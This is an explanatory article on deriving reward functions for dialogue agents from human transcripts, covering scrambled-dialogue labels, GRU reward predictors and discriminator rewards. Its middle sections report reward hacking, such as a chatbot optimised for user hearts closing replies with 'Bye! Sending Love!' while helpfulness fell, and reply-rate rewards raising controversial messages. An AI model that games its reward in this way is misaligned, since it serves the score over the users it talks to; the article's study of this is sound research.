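# Learning a dialogue reward from human conversations: how it is checked and when it can be trusted

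## Why a dialogue agent needs a reward, and what "true reward" can mean

A conversational agent is a program that replies to what a person says. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out replies, gets a number for each, and shifts towards the replies that get higher numbers. The number is the reward, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. The rule is much less obvious for conversation than for a board game, where it can be based on who wins.

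In 2018 and 2019, a group at the University of Lincoln and Samsung Research tried to derive the reward rule from transcripts. Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*, took written conversations between people, replaced some replies with replies from other conversations, and had a program score each result by how much of the original was left. Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, then trained chatbots on the same kind of score. This is a human-likeness reward, meaning that it is higher the more a dialogue resembles real human dialogue. Nobody has to label the dialogues. How far to trust the reward depends on what it should be faithful to, and the papers differ on what that is.

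### One exchange as a reinforcement-learning problem

Both papers include the same conversation from Persona-Chat, a public dataset of nearly 19,000 small-talk dialogues. Speaker A asks what B is doing today. B answers, "i'm good, i just got off work and tired, i have two jobs." A says they just watched a horror movie. Suppose an agent has to speak for B from here on.

The *state* is the conversation so far, including the remark about the movie. The *action* is the agent's reply. (The real B wrote that they would rather read, and had read about 20 books that year.) The agent then receives a *reward* for the reply, A says something further, and the longer conversation becomes the new state. A *turn* is one such exchange, made up of one speaker's remark and the other's reply. The *policy* is the rule or model the agent uses to choose what to say next. It is a function from states to actions,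 or to probabilities over actions.

Systems differ in what counts as a single action. The 2019 chatbots chose each reply from 20 ready-made candidates. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), the agent composed its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of 20,000. Each token was an action, and the reward depended on how a person responded to the finished utterance.

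The agent's goal is to collect a high total over the conversation, which may mean giving up some reward on the next reply. That total is the *return*:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues set it to 0.99 in 2019, so a reward ten turns away keeps about 90% of its value. Suppose a charming goodbye earns 1 point and ends the chat, while a question earns half a point and leads to five more turns worth half a point each. Although the goodbye has the higher reward, a policy that maximises return will ask the question, because its return is about 2.9, compared with 1 for the goodbye.

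An agent could also learn by copying, by being trained to reproduce what the human said in the transcript. Jaques and colleagues object that a remark usually has many acceptable replies and no perfect one, and that copying mostly teaches a model to memorise its corpus. Memorising is less of a worry with today's much larger models, but the first objection still holds, and a reward can give credit to a good reply that no transcript contains.

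Developers of large language models now use both methods, training the model first by copying and then with rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage for ChatGPT: the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves.

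### Why a restaurant line is easier to score than small talk

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone system that gave out information about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge. They scored each call as

$$R = 20 \times \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} - N,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a successful call and 0 for a failed one, and $N$ is the number of turns. The formula fits the purpose. Callers want their information, and they want it quickly.

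Even so, people can disagree about whether a call succeeded. In an example from Su and colleagues, a paid caller is told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system names a restaurant, and the caller asks for the number, gets it and says goodbye. The call takes three turns, so it scores 17 points as a success and −3 as a failure. It failed according to the instructions, because the address never came up. The caller, who had received everything he asked for, counted it a success. Outside the laboratory, there are no instructions to check the call against, and real users often will not stay on the line to say whether it succeeded.

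Small talk has no task to complete. It is even unclear whether a reward should treat more turns as good or bad, since a short chat may mean boredom and a long one may be a quarrel. Jaques and colleagues (2020) compared the replies that users had voted up with the rest, found no link to longer conversations, and concluded that what to optimise "remains open". *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, still describes the objectives of social chat as ambiguous and subjective, in contrast to mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer.

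### Where else the reward can come from

Several works set out the options for a reward before transcripts became a popular source of one. *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) notes that completion rate is an easy reward when the dialogue has a task, and that researchers had otherwise fallen back on hand-written rules. Jiwei Li and colleagues, for instance, added up scores for ease of answering, information flow and coherence, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 chosen by experiment. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out that designing such a function takes substantial knowledge of the domain.

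Task success extends somewhat beyond restaurants and hotels. In a programming forum, a dialogue succeeds if the question gets a correct answer.

Paid ratings are also used for open-ended conversation. Iulian Serban and colleagues paid crowdworkers to grade candidate replies from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (highly appropriate and interesting) and trained a model to predict the grades. Meta's main reward for its chat characters comes from trained annotators who compare two replies and pick the more engaging one. Collecting these judgements is expensive because a reward model needs a great many of them.

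Users' own reactions can serve as a reward without extra labeling. Jaques and colleagues computed rewards from signs such as laughter and positive sentiment in the user's next message. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried several such signals on 3.1 million chatbot messages, including whether the user replied. When they used that signal to choose the chatbot's replies, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because provocative messages get more answers. Choosing replies for joyful reactions of at least five words halved the share instead.

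A reward can be learned from transcripts of people talking to each other without annotators or a deployed product. *Semi-Supervised Dialogue Policy Learning via Stochastic Reward Estimation* (2020) links the growing interest in these transcripts to the arrival of large dialogue corpora and the expense of keeping real users in the training loop. Many methods of that time still needed someone to annotate every state and action in the corpus. Methods that scramble conversations, or that train a discriminator (a classifier that tells human dialogue from machine dialogue), don't need those annotations. Both assume that the human side of the conversation is a model of good behaviour. Su and colleagues had already questioned this assumption in a related setting, where researchers inferred a reward from human experts standing in for the machine. They wrote that there is no reason to suppose that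 the expert acts optimally.

### Three things that go by the name of true reward

In 2018, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used "true dialogue rewards" to mean the scores produced by scrambling the dialogues. A turn scores +1 if the reply is the one the human gave at that point and −1 if it comes from another dialogue. The dialogue's score is the sum over its turns, so an eight-turn dialogue scores between −8 and 8. A clearer name for this score is the *constructed label*. It contains no error, but only because the program that scrambled the dialogues also defined the score.

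"True reward" can instead mean *people's ratings* of the dialogue. In the 2019 study, 15 judges rated dialogues from 1 to 5 for fluency, engagingness and consistency. Ratings reflect people's opinions of the conversation, but opinions vary, and much of a single rating is noise. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. Training a reward model on these judgements barely changed its accuracy on labels from one randomly picked annotator, which stayed around 59%. On the pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

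Reward hacking means raising the reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure. In work on this problem, the true reward is *what the designer wants from the agent*. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, treat it as unknown and treat any reward that can be computed as a proxy for it. By this definition, the constructed label and the ratings are both proxies.

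B's line about having two jobs shows how the three can differ. In its own conversation, its constructed label is +1. If the scrambling program puts the same line after a stranger's "how are you?" in another dialogue, the label becomes −1 because the line came from elsewhere, even though it answers the question well. A judge who saw only the text would probably rate the line well in both places, as fluent and friendly. A designer who does not want a machine to pass itself off as a tired human with two jobs would reject it in both.

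The mix-up affects how the reported correlations should be compared. Serban's predictor reached a correlation of 0.40 with the judgements of paid crowdworkers. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues reported in 2018 that their own predictor did better, but they measured its correlation with constructed labels. The two figures therefore measure success at different tasks, and detecting transplanted sentences is, unsurprisingly, easier for a model than predicting human taste.

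### Pearson correlation

The correlation in these papers is nearly always Pearson's. It measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. For pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

A pair adds to the top of the fraction when both numbers lie on the same side of their averages, and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. Dividing by the bottom rescales the result to between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation.

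Take four invented dialogues with constructed labels 8, 4, −4 and −8 and average ratings 4, 5, 1 and 2. The means are 0 and 3, the numerator is 32, the denominator is 40, and $r$ is 0.8, which would usually be considered strong. But the label misorders the two good dialogues and the two bad ones, so the whole correlation comes from the gap between good and bad. An agent that already speaks fairly well has to choose among good replies, and this label would lead it to choose the worse ones. Pearson's $r$ also ignores constant errors, so adding three points to every prediction would leave it unchanged.

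The correlation also depends on the sample, and training changes the sample. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some starting policy produces. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same definition. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, average speed is a sound proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. Once training maximises speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes end up worse than at the start.

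A stricter standard, that raising the proxy must never lower the true reward, is of little use. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that if the policy can be any rule, including one that involves chance, this standard is met only when one of the two rewards gives everything the same score.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies Meta AI, a working chatbot whose users can put a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a model to predict the hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to win hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave them. The team then used the prediction as one of the rewards in training. With the heaviest weight on it, hearts rose by 28%, so the model's scores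 did track what people react to. But helpfulness scores fell, and when optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began closing its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart as they end a conversation.

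## Making labels by scrambling human conversations

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues constructed their labels by taking many real conversations from Persona-Chat and using a program to damage them by known amounts. How people produced these conversations affects what a model can learn from the damage.

### Small talk in character

For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) collected Persona-Chat through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Some workers wrote 1,155 personas, which are character sketches of at least five short sentences ("I am an artist", "I have four children"). Other workers were each given a persona and chatted in character with a random partner. The team told them to chat naturally and get to know each other. When early participants talked about themselves too much, the team added an instruction to both ask and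 answer questions. Messages could have at most 15 words, and each speaker had to take at least six to eight turns.

The conversations are therefore brief, friendly exchanges about jobs, pets, food and hobbies. People mostly stayed in character. *MoCoRP* (2025), which uses a version of the data, counts about 1.5% of the relations between persona and reply as contradictions.

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues had 17,877 training conversations, but these seem to be about 9,000 separate conversations, each used twice, once with each speaker in the agent's place. Zhang and colleagues report only 10,907 conversations in all, and *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) gives 8,939 for training. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), who ran a chatbot competition on the data, list 17,878 training conversations in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, which is exactly double 8,939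 and one more than Cuayáhuitl and colleagues had.

### The algorithm, step by step

Call the speakers A and B, with B in the place that an agent will later fill. For a dialogue of $T$ turns, the program makes $T+1$ copies, numbered $n = 0, 1, \dots, T$. It builds copy $n$ like this:

1. Set the score to $T - 2n$.
2. Go through the turns in order, keeping A's line in each.
3. In the first $n$ turns, replace B's reply with a reply taken at random from another dialogue. In the remaining turns, keep what B said.
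4. Save the finished copy with its score.

At +1 for each of its $T-n$ real replies and −1 for each of its $n$ foreign ones, copy $n$ scores

$$R = (T - n) - n = T - 2n.$$

The conversation about the two jobs and the horror movie has eight turns. Copy 0 is the original, and it scores 8.

Copy 3 replaces B's first three replies with the ones that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues print for this dialogue. B now answers "what are you doing today?" with a remark about a singer who has gone pop, responds to the horror movie with "i am good how about you", and responds to A's comment on the cooler weather by complaining about driving a Honda Civic. From the fourth turn on, B's replies are the original ones, about working in the movies as a stunt double and helping out their mother. The score is 2, which is the five real replies minus the three foreign ones.

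Copy 8, which has a score of −8, contains none of B's original lines. When A says that B's mother must appreciate the help, B asks whether it is bad to hate pumpkins and trees.

Each replacement damages the conversation in two places, because A's next line still responds to the original reply. In copy 3, B complains about the Honda, and A answers "yes!" and tells a story about letting their son watch "them" too, meaning horror movies. A real person would probably ask B what they were talking about. The scrambled dialogues contain no examples of this, because A always continues as if B had given the original reply.

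The score also depends on length. A flawless six-turn dialogue and an eight-turn dialogue with one bad reply both score 6. *SelF-Eval* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same labels but avoids this by scoring the share of turns left intact, $(T-n)/T$, which gives the flawless dialogue 1 and the damaged one 0.875.

Both formulas give every bad reply the same penalty. Ma and colleagues concede that this may be wrong. Replacing a greeting may do less harm than replacing a later turn, and once three replies out of six are nonsense, a fourth may make little difference.

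### From 17,877 dialogues to 149,308 examples

A dialogue with $T_i$ turns yields $T_i + 1$ copies. Over $N$ dialogues, the number of examples is the number of turns plus the number of dialogues:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (T_i + 1) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i + N = 131{,}431 + 17{,}877 = 149{,}308.$$

That is exactly the number of training examples in the 2018 paper. The turn count comes from a companion paper. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards* (Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same data. The test set's 999 dialogues and 7,793 turns should give 8,792 examples, but the 2018 paper reports 8,704, which is 88 fewer.

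Only 12% of the training examples are undamaged conversations. The scores within each family of copies are symmetrical around zero, so the average label over the training set is zero. The examples are also less varied than their number suggests, because all the copies of a dialogue share A's side of it.

### The reward predictor

Scoring a dialogue that the program did not scramble requires a reward predictor, which is a model trained to estimate the constructed label from the text. The 2018 predictor works in three stages.

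It first turns words into numbers using GloVe, a public table that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers). Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The vectors in the chosen table have 300 numbers each, and Cuayáhuitl and colleagues kept the first 100 to save computation. They represent a sentence of $N$ words with vectors $c_1, \dots, c_N$ by the average:

$$x = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} c_k.$$

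The sentence vectors then go, in order, into a gated recurrent unit, or GRU. This is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory $h_t$, here a list of 256 numbers. At each sentence $x_t$ it computes

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}), \\
\bar{h}_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})), \\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \bar{h}_t.
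\end{aligned}$$

The $W$s and $U$s are weights adjusted in training, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The candidate memory $\bar{h}_t$ combines the new sentence with the old memory, scaled down by $r_t$. Then $z_t$ sets how much of the old memory the candidate replaces, from almost none when $z_t$ is near 0 to almost all when it is near 1. A network like this can in principle count bad replies as it reads, which it needs to do to predict the label.

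There are two such layers, the second reading the memories of the first, with a step after each that rescales the numbers to keep training stable. A final layer reduces the 256 numbers to one, the predicted score $\hat{y}$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|,$$

where $y_i$ is the constructed label of example $i$ and $M$ is the number of examples. Predicting 5 for a dialogue labelled 8 costs 3 points. A model that always guessed 0 would be off by about 4.4 points on average over the nine copies of an eight-turn dialogue.

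The network has about 668,000 adjustable weights, far fewer than today's language models have. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained separate versions that read 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 or 50 sentences of a dialogue.

### What the average throws away

Averaging word vectors discards word order. "I love dogs but I do not like cats" and "I love cats but I do not like dogs" contain the same words, so they have the same sentence vector, and the predictor can't distinguish them. It also can't distinguish a sentence from the same words in alphabetical order, so it can't detect broken grammar. Changing a single word has little effect too, because sentences in the data average about 11 words. Replacing "always" with "never" changes only about one-eleventh of the average.

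Dinan and colleagues found the same weakness in F1, a measure used in their competition that counts the words a chatbot's reply shares with the real human reply, in any order. A program that answered every message with "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6 on the test set, slightly above the 19.5 scored by the best chatbot in the competition.

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues' agents could not exploit this because they chose among sentences that people had written, but an agent that composes its own sentences could.

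The average does keep some information about the subject. Mesgar, Bücker and Gurevych (2019), in *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels*, replaced one line of a dialogue with a line from another and tested whether various methods could identify the original. The simplest method averaged the word vectors in each line, leaving out very common words, and chose the version whose neighbouring lines were more similar. On DailyDialog, a collection of short written conversations about everyday life, it was right 65% of the time without any training on dialogue, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better than guessing on Switchboard, a set of phone calls that average 192 lines, where replacing one line hardly changes the overall similarity.

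### The bad replies always come first

Step 3 of the printed algorithm always replaces the *first* $n$ replies, so it uses only one of the 56 ways to choose three turns out of eight. Ma and colleagues place their replacements at random.

If the code that ran matched the printed version, every damaged dialogue starts badly, and any dialogue with a good first reply stays good to the end. The predictor can therefore get the score by finding the turn at which B starts making sense. It gets no examples of conversations that begin well and then go wrong, even though a chatbot can easily manage a greeting and become incoherent later. *Knowledge-based Conversational Search* (2019) describes a method that does produce such examples, by appending a second, randomly chosen dialogue to the first so that the subject changes partway through. The paper calls this the most realistic of its corruption methods.

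The fixed order also makes short extracts uninformative. In an eight-turn dialogue, the last three lines are identical in copies 0 to 6, whose scores run from 8 down to −4. The first three lines only distinguish the original from the other copies. No predictor could do well on such an extract, which helps to explain why Cuayáhuitl and colleagues got strong correlations only with ten or more sentences. This result only weakly supports their conclusion that conversational agents should use long histories, because a label that counts replies over a whole dialogue will always favour a model that reads the whole dialogue.

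### What the predictor can learn, and what it never sees

Each replacement is a line that a person wrote while chatting with a stranger, so on its own it is as fluent and human as the reply it displaced. The predictor therefore has to rely on how well the replacement fits the lines around it. The main clue is a mismatch of topic, such as a Honda Civic in a conversation about horror movies. Inconsistencies among B's own lines may be a second clue, because the replacements come from people playing many different characters.

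Some random replies, like the line about two jobs, happen to fit but still get −1. In another fully scrambled version of the same dialogue, from the companion paper, B responds to the horror movie with "do you have any hobbies?" Lines like this are probably common in Persona-Chat, where everyone had instructions to ask questions. So the predictor has to learn that some acceptable replies are bad.

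The opposite gap seems more serious for a reward. None of the low-scoring examples contains a reply that stays on the subject but is bad for some other reason:

- *Dull replies.* If the real B gave a lifeless answer, it still earned +1.
- *Repetitive replies.* Random draws from thousands of dialogues will seldom make B say the same thing twice.
- *False replies.* The label depends on where a sentence came from, and a true sentence and a false one from the same place score alike.
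- *Machine-written replies.* There are none in the data at all.

The scores for such replies depend on how the network generalises. An agent that answered everything with a bland remark on the current subject would probably score well, because replies that matched the topic in training were nearly always real.

Dinan and colleagues found a related weakness in models that pick the next reply from 20 candidates, one real and 19 wrong ones drawn at random. When they added an exact copy of the other person's last message as another wrong candidate, most of the models became less accurate, apparently because they had learned to look for words shared with the previous line. Comparing averaged word vectors is prone to the same mistake, because an exact copy of a sentence gets the highest possible similarity score.

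Ma and colleagues' results suggest that better language processing alone does not fill these gaps. Their model builds on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that takes word order into account, and learns from dialogues with randomly replaced turns. They compared its scores with people's ratings of individual replies using Spearman correlation, which is Pearson's $r$ computed on rankings. The correlation was 0.28 for relevance but only 0.04 for fluency. For interestingness it was 0.18, while FED, a metric that uses no scrambled dialogues, reached 0.41. FED measures how likely a chatbot is to follow the conversation with stock praise or complaints. Ma and colleagues attribute part of FED's advantage to its chatbot's training on Reddit. To improve fluency, they suggest dropping or adding words in the training dialogues, so that the model also learns from bad sentences.

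### Other ways to damage a conversation

Shuffling a conversation's lines keeps the topic constant, so a model has to learn something about order, such as that answers follow questions. Shuffling is the standard test in work on coherence, but it is an easy one. *DynaEval* (2021) rejects shuffling all the lines as too simple and shuffles only one speaker's lines. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) includes shuffled Persona-Chat dialogues only as a baseline for finer tests.

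Mesgar and colleagues compared four ways of damaging a conversation. The table shows the share of DailyDialog pairs in which each method picked the original over the damaged version. The trained model was trained on the kind of damage it was tested on, and also to recognise questions, statements and requests.

| Damage | Averaged word vectors | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the lines | 57% | 96% |
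| Shuffle one speaker's lines | 67% | 89% |
| Move one line | 51% | 88% |
| Replace one line | 65% | 83% |

The trained model had the most trouble detecting a single replaced line, perhaps because some random lines fit. Scrambling is much easier to detect when it affects several replies, as in most of the copies Cuayáhuitl and colleagues made. A model trained on one kind of damage can also detect another. When trained only on replaced lines, Mesgar and colleagues' model lost just 3.2 percentage points on fully shuffled dialogues.

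Other schemes remove particular clues. *Measuring Semantic Coherence of a Conversation* (2018) swaps all of one speaker's lines for those of a speaker in another conversation. The new lines still belong together, so a model can't find the fault from that speaker's lines alone. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) shuffles, reverses, drops or replaces the lines before a reply. It also replaces 30% of the words with random ones, which produces broken sentences that the 2018 data lacks.

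Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DEAM*, edit the content of real replies. Their program converts each line into a graph of concepts and the relations between them, changes the graph, and has a language model turn it back into a sentence. It makes four kinds of change:

- It makes a speaker contradict something they said earlier.
- It switches pronouns and nouns, so that they refer to the wrong person or thing.
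- It swaps in concepts from elsewhere in the same conversation, for instance "listen" for "watch".
- It deletes questions and details, so that the speaker seems less engaged.

Models trained on shuffled or replaced lines did no better than chance at recognising these edited dialogues, but a model trained on the edits could still recognise shuffled and replaced lines.

Ghazarian and colleagues then compared the kinds of damage by training the same classifier on the same human dialogues and changing only the damage. On 125 conversations rated by people for coherence, training on the edits gave a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, compared with 0.32 for the best older method. On a larger set of 2,200 conversations the gap was much smaller, 0.19 against 0.15. When they left out the edits that deleted questions and details, the correlation with overall quality on the smaller set fell from 0.55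 to 0.35. The classifier evidently learned something from examples of dull conversation that it did not learn from the other edits.

Only the damaged dialogues pass through the language model, which loses details such as verb tense, so a classifier could learn to detect the model's style instead of the damage. That can't fully explain the classifier's success, because it also recognised ordinary replaced lines, which had never been through the model.

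A cheaper way to make the task harder is to take the wrong replies from conversations on the same topic. In 2019 Cuayáhuitl and colleagues suggested choosing distractors from similar dialogues, though their aim was to make the agent's conversations more engaging and consistent. But the closer the topics are, the more often a supposedly wrong reply will be a good one. DailyDialog++, one of the datasets that Ma and colleagues used, avoids this by giving each context five relevant replies, five irrelevant ones and five adversarial ones, which people wrote to resemble the context without fitting it. This requires paying people to write replies, whereas the main attraction of scrambling is that it needs only transcripts.

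*FineD-Eval* (2022) uses a different method for each quality it measures. For coherence, it shuffles the lines. For likeability, it sorts unaltered dialogues with an emotion classifier. Dialogues in which every line is positive are the good examples, and those with fewer than two positive lines are the bad ones. Because the bad examples are also intact human conversations, a model can learn that some human conversations are better than others. It can't learn this from the 2018 labels, which give every real reply +1. The labels are no longer certain, though, because the classifier can misread a line and a cheerful conversation isn't always likeable.

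## Discriminators that tell human dialogue from machine dialogue

A discriminator learns to tell conversations between people, labelled 1, from conversations in which the agent spoke, labelled 0. Its training data therefore include machine-written lines, which a reward usually has to score and which the scrambled dialogues lack. The labels still require no manual annotation, because whoever runs the agent knows which lines it produced.

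The discriminator learns from these examples to estimate the probability $D(x)$ that dialogue $x$ is human. The agent's reward is $D(x)$ or a function of it. The approach comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method that trains a generator and a discriminator against each other and that had worked well for images.

### What the score measures

With equal amounts of human and agent text, training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss

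$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{human}}}[\log D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{agent}}}[\log(1 - D(x))],$$

where $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ is the probability that people produce dialogue $x$, and $p_{\text{agent}}(x)$ is the probability that the agent does. Confident mistakes are expensive. A human dialogue costs 0.69 if the discriminator gives it 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01.

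Suppose the discriminator is flexible enough to set $D(x)$ separately for every dialogue. One dialogue then contributes

$$-p_{\text{human}}(x)\log D(x) - p_{\text{agent}}(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

to the loss. This is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when $p_{\text{human}}/D = p_{\text{agent}}/(1-D)$. Solving for $D$ gives the optimal discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x) + p_{\text{agent}}(x)}.$$

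The odds $D^*/(1-D^*)$ are therefore $p_{\text{human}}/p_{\text{agent}}$, and the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{agent}}(x)}.$$

The fraction on the right, called a density ratio, is how many times more likely the dialogue is to come from people than from the agent. The result holds for any behaviour a machine can imitate. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) uses it for simulated robots and arcade games.

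Suppose people answer a certain question with "i don't know" 1% of the time and the agent does so 10% of the time. Then $D^*$ for that reply is 0.09 and the log-odds are −2.3. If a second agent gives the reply only 0.1% of the time, $D^*$ is 0.91 and the log-odds are +2.3, even though the reply is the same.

The score compares human text with the text of one agent at one point in its training, so it isn't a fixed measure of quality. It is high for whatever that agent says less often than people do. Once the agent talks exactly as people do, $D^*$ is 0.5 for every dialogue, and the score can't distinguish good human conversation from bad.

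The average of the log-odds over the agent's own dialogues is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{agent}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(x)}{p_{\text{agent}}(x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{agent}} \,\|\, p_{\text{human}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are the same. An agent that maximises this average therefore ends up reproducing the whole range of human talk, if the discriminator is always up to date. If the discriminator is fixed, the ratio describes an earlier version of the agent, and the best strategy is to repeat the highest-scoring dialogue.

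The formula is also undefined for text that neither people nor the agent produce, since the ratio there is zero over zero. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025), in *Limitation Learning*, trained a discriminator on very short exchanges from films and then scored random strings of five tokens. Most got low rewards, but a few nonsensical ones got high rewards. An agent that happened to produce such a string during training would be rewarded for repeating it.

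### The discriminator's probability as a reward

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, brought this kind of training to open-ended conversation. Their agent learned from film subtitles to write a reply $y$ to the two preceding lines $x$. The discriminator read all three lines, and its probability that they were human was the reward. The agent's objective was the expected reward,

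$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}[D(x, y)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the agent's adjustable weights. They raised it by policy gradient, a method that samples a reply and changes the probability of its words according to the reward:

$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \big(D(x,y) - b\big) \sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The baseline $b$ is a second network's estimate of the expected reward for that conversation. Training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above this estimate and less likely if it is below. Training updated the agent once after every five discriminator updates.

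The formula applies the same score to every word of the reply. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers "what's your name" with "I don't know". All three words get the same penalty, even though "I" could also have begun a good answer, such as "I am John". A single score for the whole reply doesn't show which word was at fault, which is known as the credit-assignment problem.

Li and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the agent completes each unfinished reply five times, and the average score of the completions becomes the reward for the latest word. For a reply of 20 words, this means writing 100 full replies. The second trains the discriminator to score unfinished replies directly, which is much faster but makes the discriminator less accurate. They got better results from the first when they had enough time to run it.

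Training was also unstable. Within a few hours the agent's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real human replies, rose sharply. The paper's explanation is that the agent gets worse by accident in some batches, and the discriminator then recognises everything it writes as machine-generated. All its replies get low rewards, which don't show what a good reply looks like, and the agent has almost no chance of finding one by random sampling.

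To prevent this, they mixed human replies into the agent's training and gave each a reward of 1. They point out that this is the same as alternating between training on the discriminator's reward and ordinary training to copy human replies. So the first discriminator reward for open-ended dialogue worked only when combined with copying.

Human judges compared 200 of the adversarial agent's replies with those of an older system that favours replies that make the previous message easier to guess. They preferred the adversarial agent's reply 62% of the time and the older system's 18% of the time. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%.

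Li and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell the finished agents' replies from human ones. If the two were indistinguishable, it would be wrong 50% of the time. It was wrong 9.8% of the time for the adversarial agent and 37% of the time for an ordinary agent that picked each word at random according to its own probabilities. The ordinary agent scored better on this test even though many of its replies were incoherent or ungrammatical. When the task was to tell an agent's replies from randomly chosen human lines, accuracy was only 68% for the ordinary agent, compared with 95% for the adversarial agent.

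A discriminator's low accuracy can mean that the machine dialogue is good or that the discriminator is poor. Li and colleagues proposed testing the discriminator on cases where the correct accuracy is known. For example, accuracy should be 50% if both sets of text are human dialogue, and 100% if one set consists of random lines. Their own discriminator's accuracy was off by an average of 19 percentage points across four such tests.

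### A reward for every word

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, found the 2017 reward too sparse and unstable. They also worried that nothing stopped the agent from settling on one reply, possibly an ungrammatical one, for everybody. They made two changes.

They first added a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. An agent that always says the same thing has zero entropy.

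They then replaced the classifier with a network that gives a reward to each word, given the conversation and the reply so far. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. It assumes that people produce a dialogue $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the sum of the rewards for its words. Training minimises

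$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{human}}}[r(x)] + \log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{agent}}}\left[\frac{e^{r(x)}}{p_{\text{agent}}(x)}\right].$$

The first term raises the reward of human dialogues, and the second keeps the network from raising the reward of everything. Dividing by $p_{\text{agent}}$ corrects for sampling from the agent. With unlimited data, the minimum is at $r(x) = \log p_{\text{human}}(x)$ plus a constant, so the optimal reward does not depend on the agent.

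In principle, this reward is a fixed standard, unlike the classifier's. But it still measures how common a dialogue is among people, not how good it is. In practice, the second term is estimated from the agent's samples, and the estimate is unreliable for dialogues the agent seldom produces.

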